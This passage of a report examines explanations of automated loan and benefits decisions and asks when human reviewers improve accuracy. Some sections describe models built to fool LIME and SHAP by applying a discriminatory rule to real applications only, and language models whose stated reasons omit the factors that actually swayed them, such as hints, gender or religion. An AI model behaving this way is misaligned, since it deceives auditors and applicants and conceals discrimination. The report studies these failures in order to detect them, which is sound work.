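The European Commission and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national data protection authorities, are also preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply together. IAPP's *A view from Brussels* (2026) reported in June that a first draft could come soon and the final version by the end of the year. The guidelines could specify what evidence a DPIA needs when it relies on human reviewers, but they could not give an applicant refused by a clerk the right to a second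 review or require a bank to test for bias.

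## Tests of whether explanation methods are accurate

A notice can give a clear reason for a refusal and still misdescribe the model. Its accuracy depends on the method the bank used to find the reason. Researchers test whether these methods are faithful to what the model computed.

### Reasons from an additive score

In the earlier points example, the refused applicant scored 41 against a cut-off of 50. The model is additive, so the points for one input never depend on the other inputs.

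A feature attribution estimates how much each input contributed to the output. For example, the earlier comparison with applicants who narrowly passed attributed −7 points to credit history, −4 to card balance and +1 to income. These add up to −10, the gap between the applicant's score of 41 and the comparison group's average of 51.

A counterfactual explanation gives a change in the inputs that would have led to approval. A five-year credit history, as in the sample European notice, would have been enough because it earns 19 points instead of 8. Paying the card down to 30% of its limit would also have been enough if that earns 18 points instead of 9, which brings the total to exactly 50. The bank can verify both by running the changed application through the model.

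The bank has to choose a comparison group and a counterfactual to report. Anyone who makes the same choices will get the same numbers.

### When two inputs interact

Suppose the bank switches to a model in which a short credit history and a high card balance cost nothing separately but cost 10 points together. An approved applicant scores 57. The refused applicant loses the 10 points, and another 6 for a lower income, which again gives 41. The bank could calculate the points lost through each input in at least three ways:

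| Calculation | Credit history | Card balance | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start from the refused applicant and improve one input at a time | 10 | 10 | 6 | 26 |
| Start from the approved applicant and worsen one input at a time | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Average over every order of changing the inputs | 5 | 5 | 6 | 16 |

All three calculations are correct, but only the last adds up to the actual gap of 16 points. It gives the Shapley values, which come from game theory. The Shapley value of input j is:

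φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group J of inputs that leaves out j. The term v(J) is the score when the inputs in J have the refused applicant's values and the rest have the approved applicant's. In words, the bank switches the inputs from the approved to the refused applicant's values one at a time, records how much the score changes when j switches, and averages this change over all possible orders. Three inputs have six possible orders. Switching the credit history lowers the score by 10 points in the three orders where the card balance switches first and has no effect in the other three, so the average drop is 5 points.

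Shapley values divide the gap without counting anything twice, but they can mislead an applicant who wants to know what to change. If the bank gives only the largest reason, it will name income. An applicant who raised their income to the approved applicant's level would score 47, and the bank would refuse them again. Either a longer credit history or a lower card balance would have given them 51 points, enough for approval.

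*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the same problem in a procedure that Wells Fargo researchers proposed for American refusal notices. In its example, a short credit history and high card use together add 4 units of default risk, missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 units equally between credit history and card use, giving them 2 each, so a notice with two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. If the record of card use were wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

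Ranking inputs by how much changing each one alone would alter the result fails in other cases. If a penalty applies when either of two inputs is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one changes nothing, so the method attributes the penalty to neither.

### The choice of comparison group

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how much the choice of comparison group affects the explanation for a refusal. They simulated credit records, trained a common type of machine-learning model on them, and computed Shapley values for declined applicants. They compared each declined applicant with two groups of 50 applicants who had narrowly passed, one chosen at random and the other for similarity to the declined applicant in the model. The main reason for the refusal differed between the two comparisons for 32% of declined applicants.

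In one case, which they picked for its large change, the applicant had a recent missed payment and was using 53% of their credit limit. The random group also used 53% on average, but only about half of its members had missed payments, so missed payments became the main reason. Everyone in the similar group had missed payments, but they used only 27% of their limits on average, so card use became the main reason. Both comparisons are defensible, so a bank that reports a main reason should say whom it compared the applicant with.

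### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

The best-known tools for explaining complex models are SHAP, which computes or approximates Shapley values, and LIME, which fits a simple formula to the model's outputs on slightly altered copies of an application. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared these two and four other methods on the same predictions. The data included records of 1,000 German loan applicants and several thousand American criminal defendants.

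For a neural network trained on the defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in largely opposite orders. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data. The team interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 had encountered such disagreements at work. In a separate survey, 86% of responses showed that people either settled disagreements with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to settle them.

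More recent credit studies report similar findings. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs, but the input ranked first by LIME was ranked eleventh by SHAP. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compared SHAP rankings across models trained on Taiwanese credit card data. The strongest and weakest inputs kept stable positions, while the positions of others varied. The first reason in a SHAP-based notice is therefore probably more reliable than the fourth.

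Disagreement does not prove that a method is broken, because the methods measure somewhat different things. Faithfulness tests might seem able to settle which one to trust, but Shanklin's team proved that common tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The interaction model shows how. Suppose one explanation names only credit history and another only income:

- **Comprehensiveness** measures how much the result changes if the named input is reset. Resetting credit history recovers 10 points and resetting income recovers 6, so this test favours credit history.
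- **Sufficiency** measures how much of the result the named input produces alone. The short history alone leaves the approved applicant at 57, while the lower income alone brings the score down to 51, so this test favours income.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test must fit the purpose of the explanation. For refusal notices, they favour a comparison close to the approval cut-off, because applicants need to know where they fell short.

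### Models built to mislead explanation tools

A dishonest provider can design a model to mislead explanation methods. LIME and SHAP explain a model's decisions by running it on artificial applications, which often look unlike real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, trained a detector to tell the two apart. They used it to build models that applied a discriminatory rule to real applications and a harmless rule to artificial ones.

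On German credit data, the discriminatory rule considered only gender, while the harmless rule used the loan rate as a percentage of income. LIME ranked the loan rate as the most important input for 91% of test cases, and SHAP did so for 85%. The model built to deceive SHAP was imperfect, because it followed the gender rule for only 80% of applicants. A regulator could still have caught the discrimination by comparing real decisions for men and women, which is a good reason not to rely on explanations when checking for bias.

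Later work established more general limits. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call an explanation informative if it narrows down how the model could treat other applicants more than the prediction alone does. They proved that SHAP values are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth, and that counterfactuals are uninformative for smooth functions that may be arbitrarily steep. Both become informative once the model is simple enough, for example if the trees are shallow. An applicant who receives SHAP values from a very complex model therefore can't infer from them what would happen to a slightly different application.

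### Several counterfactuals, and how long they stay true

*Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposed explaining automated decisions with counterfactuals. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if they had earned £45,000. The paper acknowledged that a decision may have several counterfactuals. *Why Here and Not There?* (2022) notes that it is unclear which ones to show, or how many, and that some methods offer a varied set.

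The choice matters to the applicant. In the interaction model, either a longer credit history or a lower card balance would have led to approval. The applicant may be able to pay down a card in a few months, but a longer history takes years.

A counterfactual that is true today may also fail later. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a 32-year-old whom a bank advises to raise an account balance from $4,000 to $14,000, which takes two years. If the bank's model is complex, the applicant could still be rejected because they are now 34 or because they saved more than the suggested amount.

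One proposed remedy is for the provider to calculate the range in which the advice holds and print it in the notice. For a small decision tree trained on German data, the notice tells an applicant to save 100 marks. It says that saving more is fine but that opening a checking account would invalidate the advice. The notice cannot protect the applicant if the bank replaces the model in the meantime.

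### Language models as authors of explanations

An organisation can have a language model write the notice after other software has made the decision. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) tested how 20 language models explained refusals under seven sets of rules, including those for American public housing. In one case, a family had too many assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact alone was enough to bar them. The language model correctly cited the assets but left out the home, so a family that followed the explanation and reduced only its assets would be refused again.

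When several rules blocked a request, the weakest model cited enough of them for the person to reverse the decision in only 23% of cases. The leading commercial models did so in 92% to 99% of cases, although even strong models did worse when there were four or more independent reasons. An organisation can reduce this problem by computing all the reasons itself and checking that the model's text includes them.

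The difficulty is greater if the language model also makes or recommends the decision. Its written reasoning is also generated text, and may leave out a factor that influenced the decision. Researchers usually test for this by adding a hint to a question, such as a professor's supposed answer, and checking whether the reasoning mentions the hint when it changes the model's answer. Models often omit it, a finding that *Thought Branches* (2025) attributes to Turpin and colleagues (2023) and Chen and colleagues (2025).

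*Lie to Me* (2026) repeated the test on 12 models that reason at length before answering. In 30% of the 10,276 cases where the hint had influenced the answer, the reasoning did not acknowledge it. The omission rate ranged from 10% for the best model to 60% for the worst. These figures depend on the scoring method. For one model, a second method gave an omission rate of 28% instead of 19%.

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, used a test closer to the loan case. They gave seven models from 2025 up to 2,500 synthetic loan applications, changed one attribute at a time, and looked for factors that shifted approvals but that the models rarely cited:

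| Factor in the application | Change in approvals | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Female instead of male applicant | 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points higher | Five of the seven |
| Signs of good English | 2.1 to 4.8 points higher | Three |
| Formal tone | 3.3 to 4.4 points higher | Two |
| Minority instead of majority religion | 3.7 points higher | One |

In the test of religion, only 12.4% of the model's responses where the decision flipped cited religion. For one applicant, the responses instead described the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. A bank that copied either response into a notice would have given a plausible financial reason and concealed the factor that changed the decision.

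A model's stated reason can also be contradicted by its input. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, asked small open models to choose between possible answers to quiz questions and say what was missing from a rejected one. In about 32% of the cases where a model named a specific missing fact, that fact was in the text it had received.

Some researchers consider the hint test too strict. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that models' explanations of themselves help people or software predict what the models will do in other cases. But it also describes a model that predicted a high income, citing the person's occupation, and then reversed its prediction when only race and marital status changed. Explanations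 may well be useful on average, but a refusal notice must accurately explain the decision about the person who receives it.

### Should banks use models they can read directly?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. She called explanations of black boxes "misleading and often wrong". If an explanation matched a bank's black-box model in every case, the bank could use the explanation as its model. An explanation that doesn't always match is wrong about some applicants, who have no way of knowing that they are affected.

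The usual reply is that complex models are more accurate, and that a less accurate model wrongly refuses more people. Whether this is true for loans depends on how accurate interpretable models are on tabular data (rows and columns, like a bank's records).

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is one strong candidate. An EBM adds up a separate contribution from each input, so the bank can read the exact contributions for any applicant (*Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability*, 2025). EBMs can also include terms for pairs of inputs. In the interaction example, the bank could read off the 10-point penalty for the combination without having to divide it between the two inputs.

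*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compared EBMs with two leading black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, on 40 datasets. It measured AUC, which in the loan case is the chance that a model ranks a random good borrower above a random defaulter. EBMs averaged 0.9188, LightGBM 0.9174 and XGBoost 0.9168. The EBMs' lead came from the 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the published averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by only about 0.001.

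Simpler models can perform far worse than complex ones. *XNNTab* (2025) reports results for seven datasets on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, logistic regression, a standard method for credit scores, scored 0.701 and XGBoost scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost scored 0.974. A decision tree, which is also interpretable, scored 0.932 on the second dataset, so most of the gap came from the choice of interpretable model.

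*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. The characteristics of a dataset predicted which method would do best when the target was a number, but not when it was a category such as "repaid" or "defaulted". A bank predicting defaults therefore has to compare methods on its own data.

Rudin's case for interpretable models is strong in loan scoring, where a good one is usually almost as accurate as a black box. It is weaker for images and free text, which these comparisons do not cover. An interpretable model with hundreds of terms can also be hard to follow, although the bank's explanation of a single decision will still be exact. A bank that prefers a black box should be able to show how much more accurate it is on the bank's own applicants.

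### What a notice can truthfully state

| How the bank finds its reasons | What it can truthfully write | What it cannot claim |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the points from an additive score | "Compared with applicants who narrowly passed, you lost 7 points for credit history and 4 for card balance." | That the order of the reasons would be the same with another comparison group |
| Reads an EBM with a term for the pair | "Your short credit history and high card balance together cost you 10 points." | That either would have cost points alone |
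| Calculates Shapley values for a black box | "Compared with an approved applicant, our method attributes the largest share of your shortfall to income." | That a higher income would have brought approval |
| Uses LIME | "A simplified approximation of our model suggests that card balance counted most against you." | That the model itself uses this simplified formula |
| Finds a counterfactual | "With a five-year credit history and no other change, this version of our model would have approved you." | That this is the only way to qualify, or that it will work in five years |
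| Has a language model write up reasons computed by another method | The same as for that method, once someone has checked the text | That advice in the text will work, unless the bank has tested it |
| Asks a language model that made the recommendation | "The system recommended refusal and gave this reason." | That this reason produced the recommendation |

The last statement is true but gives the applicant little to contest. To say more, the bank would have to change the stated factor, rerun the application several times, and see whether the recommendation changes. Even a change would show only that this factor mattered, and an unstated one might have mattered too.

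## Calculating when a human reviewer improves decisions

A bank that can explain its model's scores accurately still has to decide whether clerks may override them. When clerks override scores, they correct some of the model's errors and make new ones. A calculation can show when the new errors outnumber the corrected ones.

### The break-even condition

The calculation applies to decisions with two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing a loan. It uses three rates:

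- **e** is the system's error rate.
- **d** is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects.
- **f** is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides.

In N cases, the system makes N × e errors, and the reviewer removes N × e × d of them. The other N × (1 − e) outputs are correct, and the reviewer turns N × (1 − e) × f of those into errors. N cancels out, so review reduces errors only if:

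e × d > (1 − e) × f

Suppose a model decides 10,000 cases with an error rate of 5%, and a reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly overrides 3% of its correct decisions. The reviewer removes 200 of the 500 errors and adds 285 new ones (3% of 9,500). Review therefore raises the total from 500 errors to 585, even though the reviewer is about 13 times as likely to override a wrong decision as a correct one.

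The break-even value of f is e × d / (1 − e), or about 2.1% in this case. The table keeps the same reviewer and changes only the model:

| System's error rate | Errors without review | Removed | Created | Errors with review | Break-even f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 400 | 270 | 870 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 | 0.4% |

Human review therefore becomes harder to justify on grounds of accuracy as systems improve. A reviewer who reduces the weakest model's errors more than triples the number made by the best model.

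Some analyses leave out f, the share of correct decisions that the reviewer wrongly changes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) assumes that a checker either corrects an error or lets it pass, so review can never do harm. For the model with a 5% error rate, its formula gives an accuracy of 97% after review. With an f of 3%, accuracy is 94.15%, below the model's 95% without review. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), the product of a research seminar on oversight, treats limiting the risks introduced by human intervention, as well as those of the AI, as part of effective oversight.

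d may also fall as systems improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the finished work, the cost of keeping checkers attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, a clerk who approves everything is right 99% of the time, so a bonus for accuracy gives the clerk little reason to open the files. The experiments and workplace records discussed later provide measured values of d and f.

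### Reviewing only the doubtful cases

The bank can avoid most of the harm by sending clerks only the files where the model is likely to be wrong. Suppose the bank flags 1,000 of the 10,000 files, and these contain 300 of the 500 errors. The same reviewer removes 120 errors and creates 21 (3% of the 700 correct files), leaving 401 errors in total. The break-even f for the flagged files is about 17%.

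The other 9,000 files contain only 200 errors. If the reviewer checked those too, they would remove 80 errors and create 264.

Selective review depends on flagging the files that are more likely to contain errors. If 1,000 files were instead chosen at random, they would contain about 50 errors, and the reviewer would correct 20 but introduce 28 or 29. A model's overall accuracy does not show how well it flags errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target, one needed humans to review 39.2% of cases and the other 29.6%.

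Small technical choices can also change how many cases reach a person. Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, had eight configurations of one language model sort 1,200 British parliamentary questions by topic. Their accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that flagged every answer with a score below 0.99 would have sent 0.9% of answers to a reviewer under one configuration and 41.0% under another. Flagging only the questions on which the configurations disagreed would have missed many errors, because on 191 questions all eight chose the same label and it differed from the human coders' label.

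The reviewer may also be less effective on flagged cases, since these are often hard for people too. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), when a model had low confidence on a question, people who saw its suggestions still adopted 61% of the wrong ones.

Another option is to have a second clerk confirm every override. If the two clerks judge independently, they will agree to override 16% of errors and 0.09% of correct outputs. Across all 10,000 files, they would remove 80 errors and create about 9. The second clerk would open only the 485 files that the first wanted to change. Real clerks who read the same payslips will share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

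### Adding the cost of reviewing time

A review can reduce errors and still cost more than it saves. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, compares the expected loss from accepting an output with the expected loss from reviewing it, including any errors that remain afterwards. If an error costs L and a review costs c, Lonkar's rule becomes, in the notation used here:

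[e × d − (1 − e) × f] × L > c

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and a clerk costs €40 an hour. Each review then costs about €6.70. Reviewing the 1,000 flagged files prevents a net 99 errors, which is worthwhile if an error costs more than about €67. If f were only 1%, reviewing all 10,000 files would prevent a net 105 errors, but it would be worthwhile only if an error cost more than about €635.

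*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested a similar calculation on an AI reviewer. The reviewer's instructions counted a lookup as 3 minutes and a missed error as 10 hours. Under those instructions, checking every line was worthwhile only if the error rate exceeded 4.5%. The reviewer nearly always checked either every line or none, and it switched between the two near that threshold.

Reviewing one file also delays the others. According to *Queue & AI* (2026), AI relieves an overloaded office only if reviewing its drafts and repairing missed errors take less staff time than doing the work by hand. Suppose an application takes 30 minutes to process by hand, an AI draft takes 10 minutes to review, and a missed error takes two hours to repair. If reviewers miss an error in 10% of drafts, each application takes an average of 22 minutes and the office saves time. If they miss one in 20% of drafts,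 the average rises to 34 minutes and the queue grows.

### When AI agents decide faster than people can check

Reviewers' time is also limited, and spending more money increases it only slowly. According to *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), the number of cases multiplied by the time each one needs must not exceed the time reviewers have. Five clerks who each review for six hours a day have 1,800 minutes, enough for 180 ten-minute reviews. If the software sends them 600 files, they have three minutes for each.

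Giving reviewers less time probably lowers d. Naito cites research on patent examiners whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. They searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less likely to be valid.

AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, make the problem worse because an organisation can run many copies at once but has to hire and train each reviewer. Naito shows that a workload that compounds eventually exceeds any capacity that grows by a fixed amount each year. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling a staff of fixed size delays that point by only 2.6 years. Naito therefore proposes limiting how much work enters review. The model is theoretical and covers fields where anybody can submit material, such as patents and court filings. A bank can control its workload more easily, unless applicants start using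 agents to apply to dozens of lenders.

*The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes what happens when people must approve each change to software written by agents but can't keep up. Reviewers begin to approve changes because automated checks have passed, without reading the code, and the approval log doesn't show whether they read it. They still have the authority to decide, but nobody has both that authority and an understanding of the change. Adding more automated checks can make this worse, because reviewers then have more signals to rely on but no more time.

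When reviewers approve everything, d and f are both zero, so the number of errors stays the same, but the reviewers' signatures make the decisions look checked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the overload "oversight saturation" and warns that it can set in unnoticed long before a visible failure. Checking afterwards may also be difficult because, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, the details of an agent's work are spread across components that can change or disappear.

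Romanchuk and Bondar suggest making someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system. This is more realistic than requiring a signature on every decision, and it could reveal patterns of error. But it would leave many individual errors for the people affected to discover.

### An applied case: errors in food benefits

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households in the United States buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits must pay part of the cost of the benefits themselves. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated three ways of choosing what an experienced employee should check before a payment goes out:

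| Method | What the reviewer checks | Assumed time | Assumed correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk scores | Whole categories, such as earned income, in the riskiest cases | 10 minutes per category | 50% |
| AI flags | Specific discrepancies that a language model finds in the file | 5 minutes per flag | 80% |
| Combined | Flags first, then categories in unflagged cases | As above | As above |

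The correction rates and the AI's performance are assumed, not measured. In the simulation, the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in a file, and 80% of its flags are right.

Of the 27 jurisdictions that started at or above the threshold, combined review brought 26 below it, risk scores alone 25 and AI flags alone 19. Where both risk scores and combined review succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewing time. Much of this gap comes from the assumptions. Out of 100 flags, 80 point to real errors and reviewers correct 64 of those, which takes about eight minutes of reviewing per correction. If one category in five contained an error, a correction through category checks would take 100 minutes.

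The main simulation also assumes that reviewers never introduce an error into a correct case, so f is zero. This assumption matters little for flags, because a reviewer could go wrong on only the 20 false ones in every 100. It matters more for category checks, where the break-even f would be only 2.6% if 5% of categories contained an error. A realistic f would therefore probably strengthen the case for flags over risk scores, although the costs of both would change.

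Even with better reviewers, AI flags cannot reveal income from a job the applicant never reported, because nothing in the file points to it. In Massachusetts, flags alone left the error rate above 6%. The simulation does not measure whether the extra checks delay payments, burden applicants with requests for documents or prevent wrongful denials.

### What the calculation leaves out

The basic condition counts all errors equally. Suppose the 1,000 flagged files are all refusals, and that a wrongful refusal costs the bank €300 in lost profit while a default costs it €4,000. The reviewer who corrects 120 wrongful refusals but approves 21 loans that default gains the bank €36,000 and loses it €84,000. The bank would prefer no review, but without it 120 people would be refused loans that they could have repaid.

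Totals also don't show who benefits from the review. If the 300 wrongful refusals are divided equally between two ethnic groups, a reviewer who corrects 60% of them in one group and 20% in the other still removes 120 errors, for an overall d of 40%. But the review has created a disparity between the groups that was not in the model's errors.

A clerk cannot detect some errors from the file alone, for example when an applicant missed a payment because of a hospital stay. Review on request can let the applicant explain such facts, so its d may be higher than that of a clerk who sees only the documents. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, goes further and argues that only human judgement can assess each case on its own merits.

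Tasioulas (2023), in *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, argues that debates about replacing judges with AI focus too much on whether the outcomes are correct. To be legitimate, a legal process should also be explainable and answerable, and involve reciprocity between the parties. Tasioulas does not think this rules out AI judges in every context.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

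Ben Green, a public policy professor at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight rules can make automated decisions seem more legitimate than they are. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that people are largely unable to do what the policies expect of them. As a result, the policies make it acceptable for agencies to use flawed systems on the assumption that a person will catch the mistakes. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

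Green proposes that agencies justify a system in two stages before adopting it. Agencies would first have to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and provide empirical evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review this justification, and agencies would need democratic approval.

The first stage would fill the gap in European impact assessments, which require only a description of oversight. Under a formula in Lonkar's paper, a bank would need about 140 independent correct outputs with no wrong overrides to show with 95% confidence that f is below 2.1%, and about 740 to show that it is below the 0.4% limit for the 1% model. The bank would also have to measure d, which requires cases where the model is known to be wrong.

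This is a reasonable demand on a large bank or a national benefits office, but a small town might need to share tests with others. The second stage suits public agencies better than private lenders. Both stages take time, and until they are finished people remain subject to the existing procedure, which may have a higher error rate than the new system. A fair test would therefore compare the system and its reviewers with current practice as well as with the system alone.

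### The defence from dignity and accountability

A human decision-maker may be worth having even if accuracy does not improve. Susienka (2026) makes perhaps the strongest case for this in *Bearing the Moral Weight*. When a judge sentences someone to life in prison, or an insurer refuses to cover a life-saving treatment, the person affected is owed a decision by someone who understands what it means for their life and takes responsibility for it. Software cannot do this, even if it always reaches the same conclusion as an expert. Susienka adds that people who hand over such decisions also diminish themselves, because they stop exercising moral judgement.

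An older argument for human review is accountability. *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023), on the Blog of the APA, reproduces a 1979 slide in which IBM warned that "a computer can never be held accountable" and so must never make a management decision. A named official can be questioned, disciplined or dismissed, but blaming them is fair only if they had the time and information to decide differently.

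Neither argument supports a token reviewer. Susienka doubts that the power to override is enough, because reviewers face pressure to agree with the software and feel less responsible for its decisions. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the right in Article 22 of the GDPR has failed to secure either accuracy or dignity. Adam-Prassl would involve people before, after and above the loop, and give those affected other ways to contest decisions.

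The dignity argument is most convincing for judges and doctors, who have personal duties to the people they decide about. It is weaker for a small consumer loan, where many applicants might well prefer a quick and accurate answer. Human review can also add errors. In the first example, having a person review all 10,000 cases leads to 85 more wrong decisions, and the people who receive them also have a claim to respect.

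## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a system's errors

The break-even condition depends on two rates that can only be found by observation: d, the rate at which reviewers correct errors, and f, the rate at which they wrongly override correct outputs. Few experiments report both. Some report only people's accuracy after seeing the output, which combines the two rates, and others report only how closely people followed the output.

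### Early experiments with risk scores

American courts use risk scores to help judges decide whom to release before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people can improve on such a score. The researchers recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated each defendant's chance of being rearrested or missing a court date. One group saw only the profiles, while the other also saw a model's estimate. The courts had released all of these defendants, so the researchers could compare the estimates with what had happened, and they paid participants more for accurate ones.

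| Who made the estimate | Average accuracy score (0 to 1) | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People with the profile only | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the profile and the model's estimate | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| The model alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

The model's estimate helped people, but they would have done better by copying it. Only 24% of participants who saw the estimate beat the model over their 25 cases. The experiment does not separate d from f, but the participants' harmful changes evidently outweighed their useful ones.

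Participants were also poor judges of when to rely on the model. Those who felt more confident did worse, and participants' ratings of the model's accuracy were not significantly related to its actual accuracy on their cases. Participants raised the model's estimate for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white ones. Much of this difference came from double-counting features such as prior convictions, which were already included in the model's estimate.

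*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In nearly all of them, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The results are in Hedges' g, the difference between two averages measured in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

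The average hides a sharp split. Where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the pooled experiments shows both patterns, with the same design and an AI that was 73% accurate in each task:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
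| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Human involvement raised the number of errors from 27 to 31 in 100 hotel reviews, but cut it from 27 to 10 in 100 bird photographs. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust themselves and when to trust the AI.

The results varied widely between experiments, and most of the AI systems tested are now old. But newer systems outperform people at more tasks, which would put more decisions in the group where human involvement made things worse.

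### Radiologists who received wrong suggestions

Most participants in the early risk-score experiments had never made such decisions before. *Automation Bias in Mammography*, a 2023 study by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, tested whether professionals resist bad advice. In the study, 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms and assigned every one a BI-RADS category, the standard rating of what a breast image shows. Beside each image was a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

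The experiment gives a value for both rates if "correcting an error" means choosing the right category despite a wrong suggestion. The last column applies those rates to a system that is wrong in 30% of cases, as this one was in the final 40:

| Radiologists | Errors corrected (d) | Correct suggestions wrongly changed (f) | Implied overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 19.8% | 20.3% | 62% |
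| Moderately experienced (11) | 24.8% | 18.7% | 64% |
| Very experienced (5) | 45.5% | 17.7% | 71% |
| Nobody, suggestions accepted as they stand | 0% | 0% | 70% |

Even with a system this poor, the less experienced radiologists would have lowered its accuracy. The very experienced group would have left it roughly unchanged, though five people are too few for a firm estimate.

It is unclear how much of this was automation bias. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not measured how the radiologists performed without AI, so some of the wrong ratings might have occurred anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that the system was simulated and that the ten correct suggestions served to establish its credibility.

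*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers rated the same 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings when they worked alone, but in only 7 of 30 with the AI. The figure for moderately experienced readers fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. Experience seems to have protected readers against the AI's false alarms, although each experience level had only three people.

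An AI's missed cancers may be a worse problem than its false alarms, because nothing on the screen prompts the reader to look again. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an experiment in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they detected, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to flag cancers. Eye tracking showed that readers looked at the cancers less often and for less time, so they missed them more because they failed to look than because they weighed the evidence and sided with the AI.

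### Civil servants, recruiters and lenders

Experimenters can usually establish the right answer for a medical image, but the right answer is less clear for decisions about public services, jobs and loans. Experiments on those decisions therefore mostly measure how closely people follow advice.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction, supposedly from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other information that gave them reason to doubt it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In the second experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow advice when it matched a stereotype about a group. The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent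 national scandal over discriminatory fraud checks had made the civil servants more alert.

This is mildly reassuring about civil servants, but the experiments only compare deference to algorithms with deference to experts. People who defer too much to both would produce the same result. The experiments also measure agreement, so they don't show how often people correct errors.

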